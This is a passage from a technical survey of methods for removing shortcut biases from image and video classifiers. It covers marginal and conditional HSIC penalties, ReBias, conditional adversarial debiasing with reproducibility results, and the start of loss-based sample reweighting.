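$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}_u=\frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(m-1)(m-2)}-\frac{2}{m-2}\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

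In the four-sample example, it gives 2/3 for the feature equal to colour and −1/3 for the feature (0, 1, 0, 1). HSIC itself cannot be negative, but the negative estimates make the average correct. There are six ways to give two of the four samples the value 1. Two copy or reverse the colour and score 2/3, and the other four score −1/3, so the estimate for a feature chosen at random from the six averages zero. The simple estimate averages 4/27 over the same six.

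The score also depends on the width of the Gaussian kernel. If the width is far too small, each sample resembles only itself, and if it is far too large, all samples look alike. In both cases the score hardly depends on how features and colours are paired. *Feature Selection via L1-Penalized Squared-Loss Mutual Information* (2012) reports that no objective criterion for choosing the kernel is known, and that a popular rule sets the width to the median distance between samples. When the penalty applies to hidden features and the width is fixed, a network could evade the penalty by shrinking all its features towards zero until the kernel no longer distinguished them, then undoing the shrinking in its last layer. The median rule prevents this because the width shrinks with the features.

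Bahng and colleagues used the unbiased HSIC estimator. They fixed the kernel width at 1 for Biased MNIST and set it to the median distance for photographs and video. Their batches had 256 samples for Biased MNIST and 128 for the other datasets.

Song and colleagues prove that, for kernels between 0 and 1, the error of their estimator is at most $8\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/m}$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 128 samples and 95% confidence, this bound is 1.36, which is useless because HSIC cannot exceed 1 with such kernels. Actual errors are much smaller but not negligible. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tested HSIC on variables that were dependent but uncorrelated, and it generally detected strong dependence. The exception they name is 128 samples with two dimensions per variable.

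A shortcut is usually a strong dependence, so it is easier to detect than to tell apart from correct classification. If 1% of the training samples are bias-conflicting, a batch of 128 contains 1.28 of them on average, 28% of batches contain none, and 36% contain exactly one. In a batch with none, a classifier that recognises digits and one that recognises colours give identical predictions, so any measure computed from those predictions gives both the same score. A larger batch helps only if conflicting samples are not too rare. At 0.1%, the lowest share in Biased MNIST, 77% of batches of 256 contain none.

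### The penalised loss and its defect

With bias labels $B$, the penalised training objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}\big(f(X),B\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(X)$ is the network's output or one of its hidden layers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient passes through the similarities between features, while the similarities between bias labels stay fixed.

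HSIC is one of several measures that fit this scheme. Some earlier methods listed in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019) penalise differences between the feature distributions for different bias values. Others it lists train a second network, the *adversary*, to predict the bias from the features while the main network learns to prevent this. Group DRO instead uses the bias labels to reweight groups. ReBias (Bahng and colleagues) keeps the HSIC penalty but replaces $B$ with the features of a biased model.

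Jaiswal and colleagues argue that methods without bias labels cannot remove a bias that predicts the class label, because nothing distinguishes it from a legitimate predictor. Bias labels identify which attribute to remove, but independence from that attribute may still be the wrong goal.

In a biased training set, the correct label depends on the bias attribute. If 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, a classifier that recognises every bird perfectly will still predict "waterbird" much more often for birds in front of water. Its predictions depend statistically on the background even though it never uses the background, so the HSIC term penalises it.

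Removing this dependence can greatly reduce training accuracy. With two equally common classes and 95% alignment, a classifier whose predictions are independent of the bias can classify at most 55% of the training samples correctly. Even the best such classifier must misclassify nearly half of the aligned samples so that its predictions have the same proportions for both bias values. In practice, $\lambda$ balances independence against the classification loss, but any positive $\lambda$ moves the optimum in the wrong direction.

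### Conditioning on the label

The repair is to require independence *within each class*. The two conditions are

$$f(X)\perp B\quad\text{(marginal)}\qquad\qquad f(X)\perp B\mid Y\quad\text{(conditional)}$$

Fairness research calls these two conditions demographic parity and equalised odds. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, the condition that holds the true class fixed, because it predicts the same class for every waterbird, and a constant is independent of everything. A classifier that relies on the background predicts differently for waterbirds on water and on land, so it violates equalised odds.

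The difference can be calculated exactly for two equally common classes and a kernel that is 1 for equal values. The conditional score in the table is the average of the HSIC values computed within each class.

| Aligned samples | Marginal, perfect classifier | Marginal, shortcut | Conditional, perfect classifier | Conditional, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0324 |
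| 95% | 0.203 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0090 |
| 99% | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0004 |

At 99% alignment, the marginal penalty is almost as high for the perfect classifier as for the shortcut. The conditional penalty ranks them correctly, but its value for the shortcut is tiny because the bias attribute hardly varies within a class. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore depends on the alignment, and the conditional penalty comes entirely from the few conflicting samples. With a batch size of 128, 28% of batches contain no conflicting samples, and the penalty is then zero for both classifiers.

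*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) argues for conditioning from a model of how biased data arise. The target attribute, which the paper calls the signal $S$, determines the label $Y$. The image contains both $S$ and the bias attribute $B$, and the way people collected the training data makes $B$ depend on $S$. One example is a camera that warns drivers of aquaplaning. Because driving on a flooded road is dangerous, all the pictures of it come from a special test facility, so a classifier can predict the label from the background.

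The proof covers the case where all relationships are linear. Let $B=\alpha_1S+\alpha_2B^*$, where $B^*$ is independent of $S$, and let $Y=\zeta_1S$. The ideal classifier $F^*$ recovers the signal and outputs $\zeta_1S$. Its covariance with the bias is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F^*,B)=\zeta_1\alpha_1\mathrm{Var}(S)$$

which is zero only if the data are unbiased, the signal never varies or the label does not depend on it. To condition on the label, one subtracts from $F^*$ and $B$ whatever a linear regression on $Y$ can predict. Since $F^*$ equals $Y$, nothing of it remains, and the conditional covariance is zero. Reimers and colleagues state that the proof extends to non-linear relationships through kernels, but they give only the linear version.

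The argument holds only if the signal determines the label exactly. If some labels are wrong, the images labelled "waterbird" include a few landbirds, which are more likely to have land behind them. Within a labelled class, the output of even a classifier that recognises every bird correctly is then statistically dependent on the background. The model also excludes biases that affect the label directly. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where pregnancy creates a real link between sex and absence.

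### Testing conditional against marginal penalties

Reimers and colleagues built conditional versions of three measures. For mutual information, they estimated the densities within each batch. For HSIC, they used a conditional variant that multiplies the centred similarity matrices by a correction computed from the labels. The third measure, the *maximum correlation coefficient*, is the highest correlation between any function of the features and any function of the bias. They trained two small networks to find these functions, which makes this measure the closest of the three to adversarial training. Its conditional form replaces correlation with partial correlation given the label.

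The first dataset contains eight-by-eight-pixel images of a cross or a square in green or violet, with some noise in hue and brightness. In all 600 training images, crosses are green and squares are violet, but in the test set shape and colour are independent. Setup I uses shape as the target and colour as the bias, and setup II reverses them. The table gives mean accuracy on the unbiased test set over 100 runs.

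| Penalty | Setup I, marginal | Setup I, conditional | Setup II, marginal | Setup II, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |
| None (ordinary training) | 81.9% | 81.9% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

Conditioning helped every measure in both setups, and it mattered more than the choice of measure. The comparison is cleanest for mutual information, because the marginal and conditional versions ran with the same settings. For HSIC in setup I, the marginal penalty selected by the search over settings was about twenty times weaker than the conditional one, but it still left accuracy below that of ordinary training.

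The gain over ordinary training is less certain. In setup II it is about 8 points, well beyond the variation between runs. In setup I it is 2 to 3.5 points and could be due to chance, since each mean has a standard error of 1.3 to 2.1. The four earlier adversarial methods did worse, and only one beat ordinary training, which it did in setup II. But Reimers and colleagues kept these methods' penalty weights within the ranges given in the original papers, so that tuning could not switch the penalty off. In setup I, those weights were 8 to 32 times as large as the weight of the conditional penalties.

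The score for ordinary training also shows how much the tuning contributed. In the training images, shape and colour predict the label equally well, and nothing marks either as the target. Yet ordinary training reached about 80% whichever was the target. Reimers and colleagues had chosen the settings separately for each setup on an *unbiased* validation set, and they conclude that this choice influences which attribute the network uses.

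They also tested whether the trained classifiers satisfied equalised odds, the condition the penalty is meant to enforce. In setup I, no conditional version passed the HSIC test in any of its 100 runs. In setup II, nearly all runs passed, including all 100 with ordinary training. The conditional penalties may have improved accuracy, but these tests provide no evidence that they did so by achieving conditional independence.

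One possible reason is the HSIC variant itself. With $G_X=HK_XH$ for each variable $X$, and $R$ for the network's features, the loss is

$$\mathrm{tr}(G_RS_YG_BS_Y),\qquad S_Y=\left(I+\tfrac{1}{m}G_Y\right)^{-1}$$

The factor $S_Y$ shrinks the part of the similarities that the label explains, but does not remove it. With two equally common classes, fully biased data and a kernel that only tests whether values are equal, a perfect classifier would still receive 44% of the marginal penalty. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces CIRCE, a measure that addresses the difficulty of conditioning within small batches. CIRCE needs one regression, which can be done before training, and then only a marginal independence penalty on each batch. Other conditional penalties repeat the regression on every batch, which makes their estimates noisier.

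Reimers and colleagues also ran the HSIC version on photographs of cats and dogs, with fur colour as the bias. They varied the percentage of dogs with dark fur and gave the same percentage of cats light fur, so the training set is unbiased at 50%. Each training set had 2,469 images, and each result is the mean accuracy of three runs on an unbiased test set.

| Dark dogs and light cats | Ordinary training | Marginal HSIC | Conditional HSIC |
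|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

On all eight partly biased training sets, the conditional penalty beat the marginal one, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. It beat ordinary training on seven, by at most 1.8 points. Much of its advantage over the marginal penalty comes from avoiding the harm the marginal penalty does.

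At 0% and 100%, every training image fits the pairing of fur colour and species, so the bias labels carry the same information as the class labels, and accuracy stays near 61% with or without a penalty. Moving from 0% to 10% conflicting images raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 17 points, about ten times the largest gain from the conditional penalty.

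## HSIC penalties when the bias is not labelled

The penalties described so far need a bias label for every training sample, which nobody can supply for a bias such as texture. ReBias (Bahng et al., 2020) replaces the label with the features of a second network that can capture little except the bias. The main network learns to classify while keeping its features statistically independent of the second network's.

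### Networks built to see only the bias

The developer first chooses a *bias-characterising model class* $G$, a family of networks whose design limits what they can learn. If the bias is towards texture, $G$ contains convolutional networks with small *receptive fields*, in which each feature depends on a small patch of the image. Such a network can recognise fur or water but not the outline of an animal. For video classifiers that rely on scenery, $G$ contains 2D networks, which process frames one at a time and cannot detect movement. Bahng and colleagues also suggest two classes that they did not test. For answering questions about pictures, $G$ would contain models that receive only the question. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it would contain models that ignore word order.

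They define an ideal class by two conditions, where $S$ is the target attribute and $B$ the bias attribute:

- *Recall*: for every joint distribution of $B$ and the input $X$, some $g\in G$ satisfies $g(X)\approx p(B\mid X)$. The class can then express the whole bias.
- *Precision*: every $g\in G$ satisfies $g(X)\perp S\mid B$. Once the bias value is known, the output of $g$ carries no further information about the target.

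On Biased MNIST, $G$ contains networks that use single-pixel filters and average their features over the image. These networks can express almost any rule about colour, so recall is good. Precision is slightly imperfect because the average also depends on how much of the image the digit covers, and a 1 covers less than an 8. Chakraborty and Das (2021) repeated the experiments for a reproducibility challenge in *RC2020 Report*. Their single-pixel network scored 10% on unbiased digits at the strongest correlations, but 15.5% when only 85% of the training images were aligned, so it had probably learned a little about shape.

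### The objective and its updates

With $f$ for the main network and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary classification loss, ReBias solves

$$\min_{f}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\,\max_{g\in G}\big(\text{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\}$$

The first term trains $f$ to classify correctly. The HSIC term measures the dependence between the features of $f$ and $g$, and the maximum over $g$ pushes $f$ away from every network in the class, including the one it currently resembles most. The last term keeps $g$ accurate on the biased training data. Since $g$ has access to little besides the bias, it can become accurate only by learning the shortcut. Without this term, $g$ would not be trained to predict the class.

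For each batch, training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold $g$ fixed and change $f$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(f,g)$.
2. Hold $f$ fixed and change $g$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}(g)-\lambda_g\,\text{HSIC}(f,g)$.

In the second update, $\lambda_g$ multiplies the HSIC term rather than the loss, so the algorithm matches the objective exactly only when $\lambda_g=1$. Bahng and colleagues set both weights to 1 in every experiment. They compute HSIC on the features just before the final linear classifier, except for video, where they use the network's outputs because this makes training more stable. After training, the developer discards $g$.

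### What independence between two networks means

Independence is a relation between random variables, and it is not obvious what it requires of two functions of the same image. Bahng and colleagues answer the question for linear functions. Let $f(x)=Ax+a$ and $g(x)=Cx+c$, and let $X$ be normally distributed with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The two outputs are then jointly normal, so they are independent exactly when their covariance is zero:

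$$f(X)\perp g(X)\iff A\Sigma C^{\top}=0$$

If each function has a single output, $A$ and $C$ are weight vectors, and the condition makes them orthogonal under an inner product that accounts for the correlations in the data.

A small example shows how the marginal penalty conflicts with accuracy when target and bias are correlated. Suppose the input consists of two standard normal numbers, shape $s$ and colour $b$, with correlation $r$, and let $g=b$. The function $f=s+wb$ has covariance $r+w$ with $g$, so independence requires $w=-r$ and gives $f=s-rb$. This function subtracts the part of shape that colour predicts, rather than ignoring colour. If the true class is the sign of $s$ and $r=0.9$, then $f$ classifies only 77% of samples correctly once shape and colour are independent, whereas $s$ alone classifies all of them correctly.

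For non-linear networks, Bahng and colleagues write that they "lack theories" to describe which pairs of functions are independent. They offer an interpretation based on pairs of images instead. The simple HSIC estimate multiplies the centred similarity matrices entry by entry, so for two images $x_0$ and $x_1$ and a fixed $g$, reducing it means reducing

$$\tilde f_{01}\,\tilde g_{01}$$

where $\tilde f_{01}$ and $\tilde g_{01}$ are the centred similarities of the two images under each network. If $g$ gives the images unusually similar features, the product falls when $f$ moves its features apart. If $g$ gives them unusually different features, the product falls when $f$ brings them together. The penalty therefore teaches $f$ the opposite *invariances*, meaning that $f$ learns to disregard the differences to which $g$ responds.

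The penalty helps with a red 3 and a red 7, which a colour network represents as similar and the main network should separate. It also helps with a red 3 and a blue 3, which the main network should bring together. But it is harmful for two red 3s, because it pushes apart two images of the same class. When 99% of the 3s are red, 98% of all pairs of 3s consist of two red 3s, and only the classification loss keeps them together.

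A toy experiment suggests that the classification loss can outweigh the competing effect. The data had one bias coordinate, one target coordinate and three classes, with no conflicting samples in training. An ordinary network scored 55% on de-biased test data, while ReBias scored 89% with a class $G$ of networks that received only the bias coordinate. The choice of input for $G$ supplied all the information about which coordinate was the bias, because the training data could not show this.

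### Coloured digits

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with three earlier methods on Biased MNIST. HEX describes an image's texture by how often pairs of grey levels occur together, and removes that description from the network's features. RUBi, developed for visual question answering, lowers the loss on examples that a biased model already answers correctly and raises it on the others. LearnedMixin, a form of product of experts, combines the outputs of the biased and main networks during training. The table gives accuracy on unbiased digits, averaged over three runs.

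| Aligned training images | Ordinary training | HEX | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 12.1% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 16.6% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 19.7% | 78.2% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

ReBias clearly leads at the two strongest correlations. At 99.5% it trails RUBi by 14 points, and at 99% it falls one point below ordinary training. At every correlation, it keeps 100% accuracy on test images with the training bias. LearnedMixin scores between 3% and 34% on those images because it avoids the digit that the colour suggests, even when that digit is correct. HEX works with grey levels, so its failure on a colour bias is unsurprising.

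The gain at 99.7% is less certain than it looks. Ordinary training had a standard error of 12.1 points there, so its result varied enormously between runs. Chakraborty and Das ran the original code and extended the comparison to weaker correlations:

| Aligned training images | Ordinary training | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 48.6% | 35.5% | 62.0% |
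| 99.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| 99.0% | 88.1% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| 98.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| 95.0% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| 90.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 85.0% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the original ones. That is roughly true for ReBias, which differs by at most 2.2 points. But at 99.7% correlation, ordinary training scored 15 points higher than in the original, which more than halves the advantage of ReBias. At 99.5%, RUBi scored 25 points lower and lost its lead over ReBias. Chakraborty and Das also report that the code for RUBi and LearnedMixin was adapted from language tasks to images and differs substantially from the original methods. The ranking of ReBias against these two methods is therefore unsettled. At every correlation from 99% down, ordinary training beat ReBias, but by no more than half a point.

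In a 2021 paper on feature augmentation, Lee and colleagues tested ReBias alongside Nam and colleagues' *Learning from Failure*, which requires no knowledge of the bias type. The BFFHQ figures cover only bias-conflicting faces.

| Dataset | Conflicting training images | Ordinary training | ReBias | *Learning from Failure* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 70.5% | 52.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2% | 97.0% | 80.6% |
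| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 22.3% | 28.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 62.2% |

On coloured digits, ReBias outperformed every other method, including the one Lee and colleagues proposed. Their ordinary baseline for these digits was a network without convolutions, and they note that ReBias relies on a special convolutional architecture. Part of its 35-point lead over the baseline at 0.5% may therefore come from the architecture rather than the penalty.

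On Corrupted CIFAR-10, ReBias did no better than ordinary training when the bias was strong, although snow, fog and compression damage look like the kind of texture it targets. Whether a receptive field is small also depends on the size of the image. The texture network that Bahng and colleagues used on ImageNet has a receptive field 43 pixels wide, which is wider than a whole CIFAR-10 image. The developer has to choose $G$ anew for each dataset and has no unbiased data to check the choice against.

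### Photographs and video

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The main network was a ResNet18 with a receptive field of 435 pixels, and the biased one was a BagNet18 with a receptive field of 43 pixels. They automatically sorted the images into nine texture clusters, then approximated unbiased accuracy by averaging accuracy over all combinations of cluster and class with more than ten images.

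ReBias raised this score from 88.8% to 90.5%. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. In a separate set of ReBias runs, replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamP raised the score by a similar amount, from 92.6% to 94.5%.

The score is also a weak test of texture bias, because BagNet18, which can use hardly anything except texture, loses no more accuracy on it than an ordinary ResNet18. BagNet18's accuracy fell by 1.8 points between the ordinary and the texture-balanced measure, from 67.7% to 65.9%, while ResNet18's fell by 2.0 points.

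Bahng and colleagues also compare the four classes in which one texture dominates with the other five. Ordinary training scored 90.6% on the first group and 86.3% on the second, while ReBias scored 94.8% and 90.4%. Both groups improved by about four points, so the gap between them barely changed. Bahng and colleagues present this as evidence that ReBias overcomes the bias, but it looks more like a general improvement than a reduced reliance on texture.

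Better evidence comes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier network misclassified, often because of misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on these photographs rose from 24.9% to 29.6%, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.6. Accuracy on artificially damaged images rose from 54.2% to 57.5%, but training on images repainted in other textures gave 61.1%.

Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results. Their graphics card limited them to batches of 16, and the gradients of ReBias grew without bound after the first pass through the data. Summing gradients over eight batches to imitate a batch of 128 did not help, because HSIC compares every pair of samples in a batch, and eight batches of 16 contain only about an eighth of the pairs in one batch of 128. The original team confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. The failure shows that the method needs more memory than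 ordinary training, but it does not refute the published figures.

For video, Bahng and colleagues trained networks on ten action classes from Kinetics, a large collection of clips, and tested them on Mimetics, which contains clips of a mime artist. ReBias raised accuracy on Mimetics from 18.9% to 22.4%, with standard errors of 0.4 and 1.3, and on Kinetics from 54.5% to 55.8%. The gain on Mimetics is probably real, but the network still misclassified most clips, and guessing would score 10%. RUBi and LearnedMixin reached only 22.4% and 12.3% on Kinetics, which means they had not learned the task.

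Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, apply the same minimax idea to transformers. One of their biased networks receives clips with shuffled frames, or a single frame repeated, so that it cannot learn movement. To measure reliance on scenery, they remove the people from each clip and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy on the original clips.

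On UCF101, a standard set of action videos, the HSIC penalty with this network lowered the ratio from 69.2% to 60.8% and reduced accuracy by half a point. On 32 actions that people find hard to recognise without movement, it lowered the ratio from 77.0% to 70.4%, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 74.5%.

Adding a second penalty, which discourages the main network from encoding the type of scene, lowered the ratio on these actions further, to 66.5%. A separate network trained to recognise places supplied the scene labels.

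Bahng and colleagues observed that unbiased accuracy on digits rose as HSIC fell during training. Kobayashi and colleagues found no such simple relation across their versions. The version with the lowest HSIC relied on scenery more than the version with the 66.5% ratio, whose HSIC was more than twice as high. They concluded that a lower HSIC does not directly mean less bias. Their HSIC estimates were also very noisy because each batch held only 13 or 17 clips.

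### The price of avoiding a biased model

ReBias needs no bias labels, but the developer must know what kind of bias to expect. This puts it in the middle of the three levels of supervision that Nam and colleagues distinguish. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) similarly distinguishes biases of a known type from unknown ones. Lee and colleagues object that ReBias is limited to the chosen type of bias and that identifying the type takes a lot of work. Chakraborty and Das add that networks with small receptive fields would not capture a bias towards shapes or background objects.

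Real biased models also break the precision condition. BagNet18 reached 65.9% on the texture-balanced ImageNet measure, where guessing among nine classes would give about 11%. Fur and feathers help make an animal recognisable, and a main network fully independent of BagNet18 would lose this information. The inner maximisation can worsen the problem because it trains $g$ to become more dependent on $f$. If $g$ can detect some of the target signal, it can learn the same legitimate features as $f$, and the penalty then discourages $f$ from using them. The single-pixel networks on Biased MNIST can hardly learn such features, which may be why ReBias works best on coloured digits.

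Bahng and colleagues reply that they use the penalty only as a *regulariser*, a term that influences the solution without fully determining it. The main network can keep a useful signal that $g$ also captures if the gain in classification outweighs the penalty. This partly answers the objection, and the Kinetics results support it, since accuracy on biased clips did not fall. But the trained networks are then not independent, so neither the linear lemma nor the theorem that HSIC is zero only under independence describes them. The outcome depends on $\lambda$, and the theory does not determine how large it should be.

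The same reply applies to the conflict between marginal independence and accuracy. When most digits are aligned, the marginal penalty penalises the correct solution as well as the shortcut, which may explain why ReBias does slightly worse than ordinary training at 99% alignment and below. The conflict is even stronger at 99.7% and 99.9%, but ReBias gains most there, probably because ordinary training learns much less about shape, so even a poorly targeted penalty on using colour helps.

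A conditional version would compute HSIC between $f$ and $g$ separately within each class. Bahng and colleagues list conditional independence among earlier approaches but do not use it. Using labelled fur colour, Reimers and colleagues found that the advantage of conditional over marginal HSIC grew with the strength of the bias (correlation 0.86). ReBias targets strong biases, so conditioning might help it, although the estimate would be noisy in a class with few conflicting samples.

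### Inferring the bias first

A biased model can also supply approximate bias labels for a penalty designed to use real ones. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) does this on Biased MNIST. The inferred labels are accurate when the bias is strong, because the biased network's features closely follow colour. When the bias is weak, the features may follow the digit instead, and the penalty would remove information about the digit, which is the target.

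*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) looks for the bias in a learned representation whose dimensions are meant to vary separately. It assumes that the dimensions most correlated with the label are the shortcut, and trains the classifier to be insensitive to them. This assumption is risky. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every image and the background matches the label in only 95% of images, so the background can show the stronger correlation only if the representation captures the background more cleanly than the bird.

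Mutual information penalties can conflict with accuracy in the same way as HSIC penalties. *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare* (2026) splits patient data into "causal" and "biased" features and penalises their mutual information. Its estimate compares pairs of features from one patient with pairs in which the biased feature comes from a patient with a different label. If both features identify the label, the two kinds of pair are easy to tell apart, so the penalty is high even if the features have nothing else in common.

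De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, recognise the conflict and calculate their penalty only on bias-conflicting samples. Their method removes neurons from an already trained network and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and in its main form it uses bias labels. The restriction to conflicting samples works well with many classes. If conflicting samples are spread evenly over the other $K-1$ bias values, the label and the bias share only

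$$I(Y;B)=\log\frac{K}{K-1}$$

For ten classes, this is about 5% of the maximum, so the penalty on a perfect classifier is small. For two classes, it is the full maximum, because a conflicting waterbird always has land behind it and a conflicting landbird always has water. The penalty is then as high for a perfect classifier as for one that relies on the shortcut.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, go back to supplied labels and condition on the class. For each class $c$ they compare the mean features $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ of samples with and without the bias attribute, and penalise

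$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2}{d}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ the number of features. This is closely related to conditional HSIC. With a linear kernel for the features and a kernel that tests equality for the attribute, HSIC within a class is $2p^2(1-p)^2\lVert\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\rVert^2$, where $p$ is the share of samples with the attribute. The factor in front is what makes the conditional penalty almost vanish on strongly biased data. Comparing the means directly leaves the factor out, but the mean of the rare group then rests on very few samples.

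Distributions with equal means can still differ, and Deng and colleagues say that their penalty guarantees neither independence nor removal of the attribute. On CelebA, they froze networks trained with group DRO and fitted a new final classifier on the biased data. The penalty raised the new classifier's worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1%. A separate classifier could still predict gender from the features with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%.

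### A loss that needs no bias model

Greenfeld and Shalit (2020), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, use HSIC without any description of the bias. They train a model $h$ so that its errors are independent of its inputs:

$$\min_h\;\text{HSIC}\big(X,\;Y-h(X)\big)$$

The difference $Y-h(X)$ is the *residual*. The method assumes that $Y=f^\star(X)+\varepsilon$, with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of $X$, so the residual of the true function $f^\star$ is independent of $X$. Unlike the marginal penalty, this loss does not conflict with accuracy, because a perfect classifier has a residual of zero everywhere. Adding a constant to $h$ does not change the loss, so the method uses the average of $Y$ to set the constant after training.

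In one example, the input is 0 or 1 and the label equals the input. One model always predicts 1, and the other predicts the input minus 0.01. If fewer than one input in 10,000 is 0, the first model has the lower mean squared error, even though it is wrong on every zero. The second model has the lower HSIC between input and error because its error is the same for both inputs, so it stays accurate if zeros become common.

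The guarantee concerns a change in how often each input occurs. Let $w(x)$ be the density of $x$ in the test distribution divided by its density in training. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both, then for any loss $\ell$ on the residuals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]=\mathrm{Cov}\big(w(X),\,\ell(Y-h(X))\big)\le M_{\mathcal F}M_{\mathcal G}\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

Here $M_{\mathcal F}$ and $M_{\mathcal G}$ limit the complexity of $w$ and $\ell$, as measured by the kernels. A small HSIC therefore limits the damage from any sufficiently smooth change in the input distribution. (The paper prints the bound without the square root, but it defines HSIC as a squared norm, so the inequality needs the root.) As Greenfeld and Shalit note, the main restrictions are that only the input distribution may change and that the change must be smooth.

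The theorem applies in principle to a changed link between bias and label if the correct label for each image stays the same. This holds when the shape of a digit determines its label, because pairing digits with new colours changes only how often each image appears. But going from 99% alignment to an unbiased test set of ten digits multiplies the density of aligned images by 0.1 and that of conflicting images by 90. A function $w$ that changes this much when only the colour changes can make $M_{\mathcal F}$ very large and the bound useless. If the training set contains no conflicting images, $w$ does not exist.

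The theorem may not apply if labels are noisy. In the two-class digit data that *Gradient Starvation* used, shape gives the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and colour follows the noisy label. Colour therefore carries information about the label that shape lacks, so reversing the link between colour and label changes $p(y\mid x)$.

Memorisation is another weakness. A network that fits every training label exactly has zero residuals, so the loss is zero whichever attribute the network uses on new images.

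Greenfeld and Shalit trained on upright handwritten digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, and their loss beat cross-entropy with all three types of network they tried. They also classified microscope images of cells by the fluorescent protein that stained them. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.4% on images from other plates and days, and from 93.8% to 95.3% on images that also came from a different microscope. Both experiments change the appearance of the inputs, but neither pairs a cue that accompanied one class in training with a different class at test time.

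## Up-weighting the samples a biased model gets wrong

HSIC penalties act on what a network represents. Another family of methods changes how much each training sample counts. If a network learns the shortcut before the task, a high early loss can stand in for the missing bias label, and the developer can give samples with such a loss a larger weight $w_i$:

$$J_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

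Giving conflicting samples larger weights makes the shortcut less useful for reducing the training loss. In Waterbirds, 95% of each class is aligned, so a weight of 19 on every conflicting image would make the background useless for predicting the label. With ten digit classes and 99% alignment, the weight would have to be 891, because only a tenth of an unbiased set is aligned. The methods below differ mainly in which network's loss they use to choose the weights and how often they measure it.

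### CVaR DRO: the worst part of the training loss

The most direct approach uses the loss of the very network it is training. It minimises the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\sup_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\;:\;q_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i q_i=1,\;q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}\Big\}$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, and none may exceed $1/(\alpha n)$. The worst-case weights put the maximum on the samples with the highest loss, so the objective equals the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training set. If eight of ten samples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 2 and 3, the ordinary average is 0.58, but CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 2.5. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the same as ERM. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that, for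 mean estimation and linear regression on mixed populations, the solution moves from the best average fit towards the best fit for the worst-off subpopulation as $\alpha$ shrinks.

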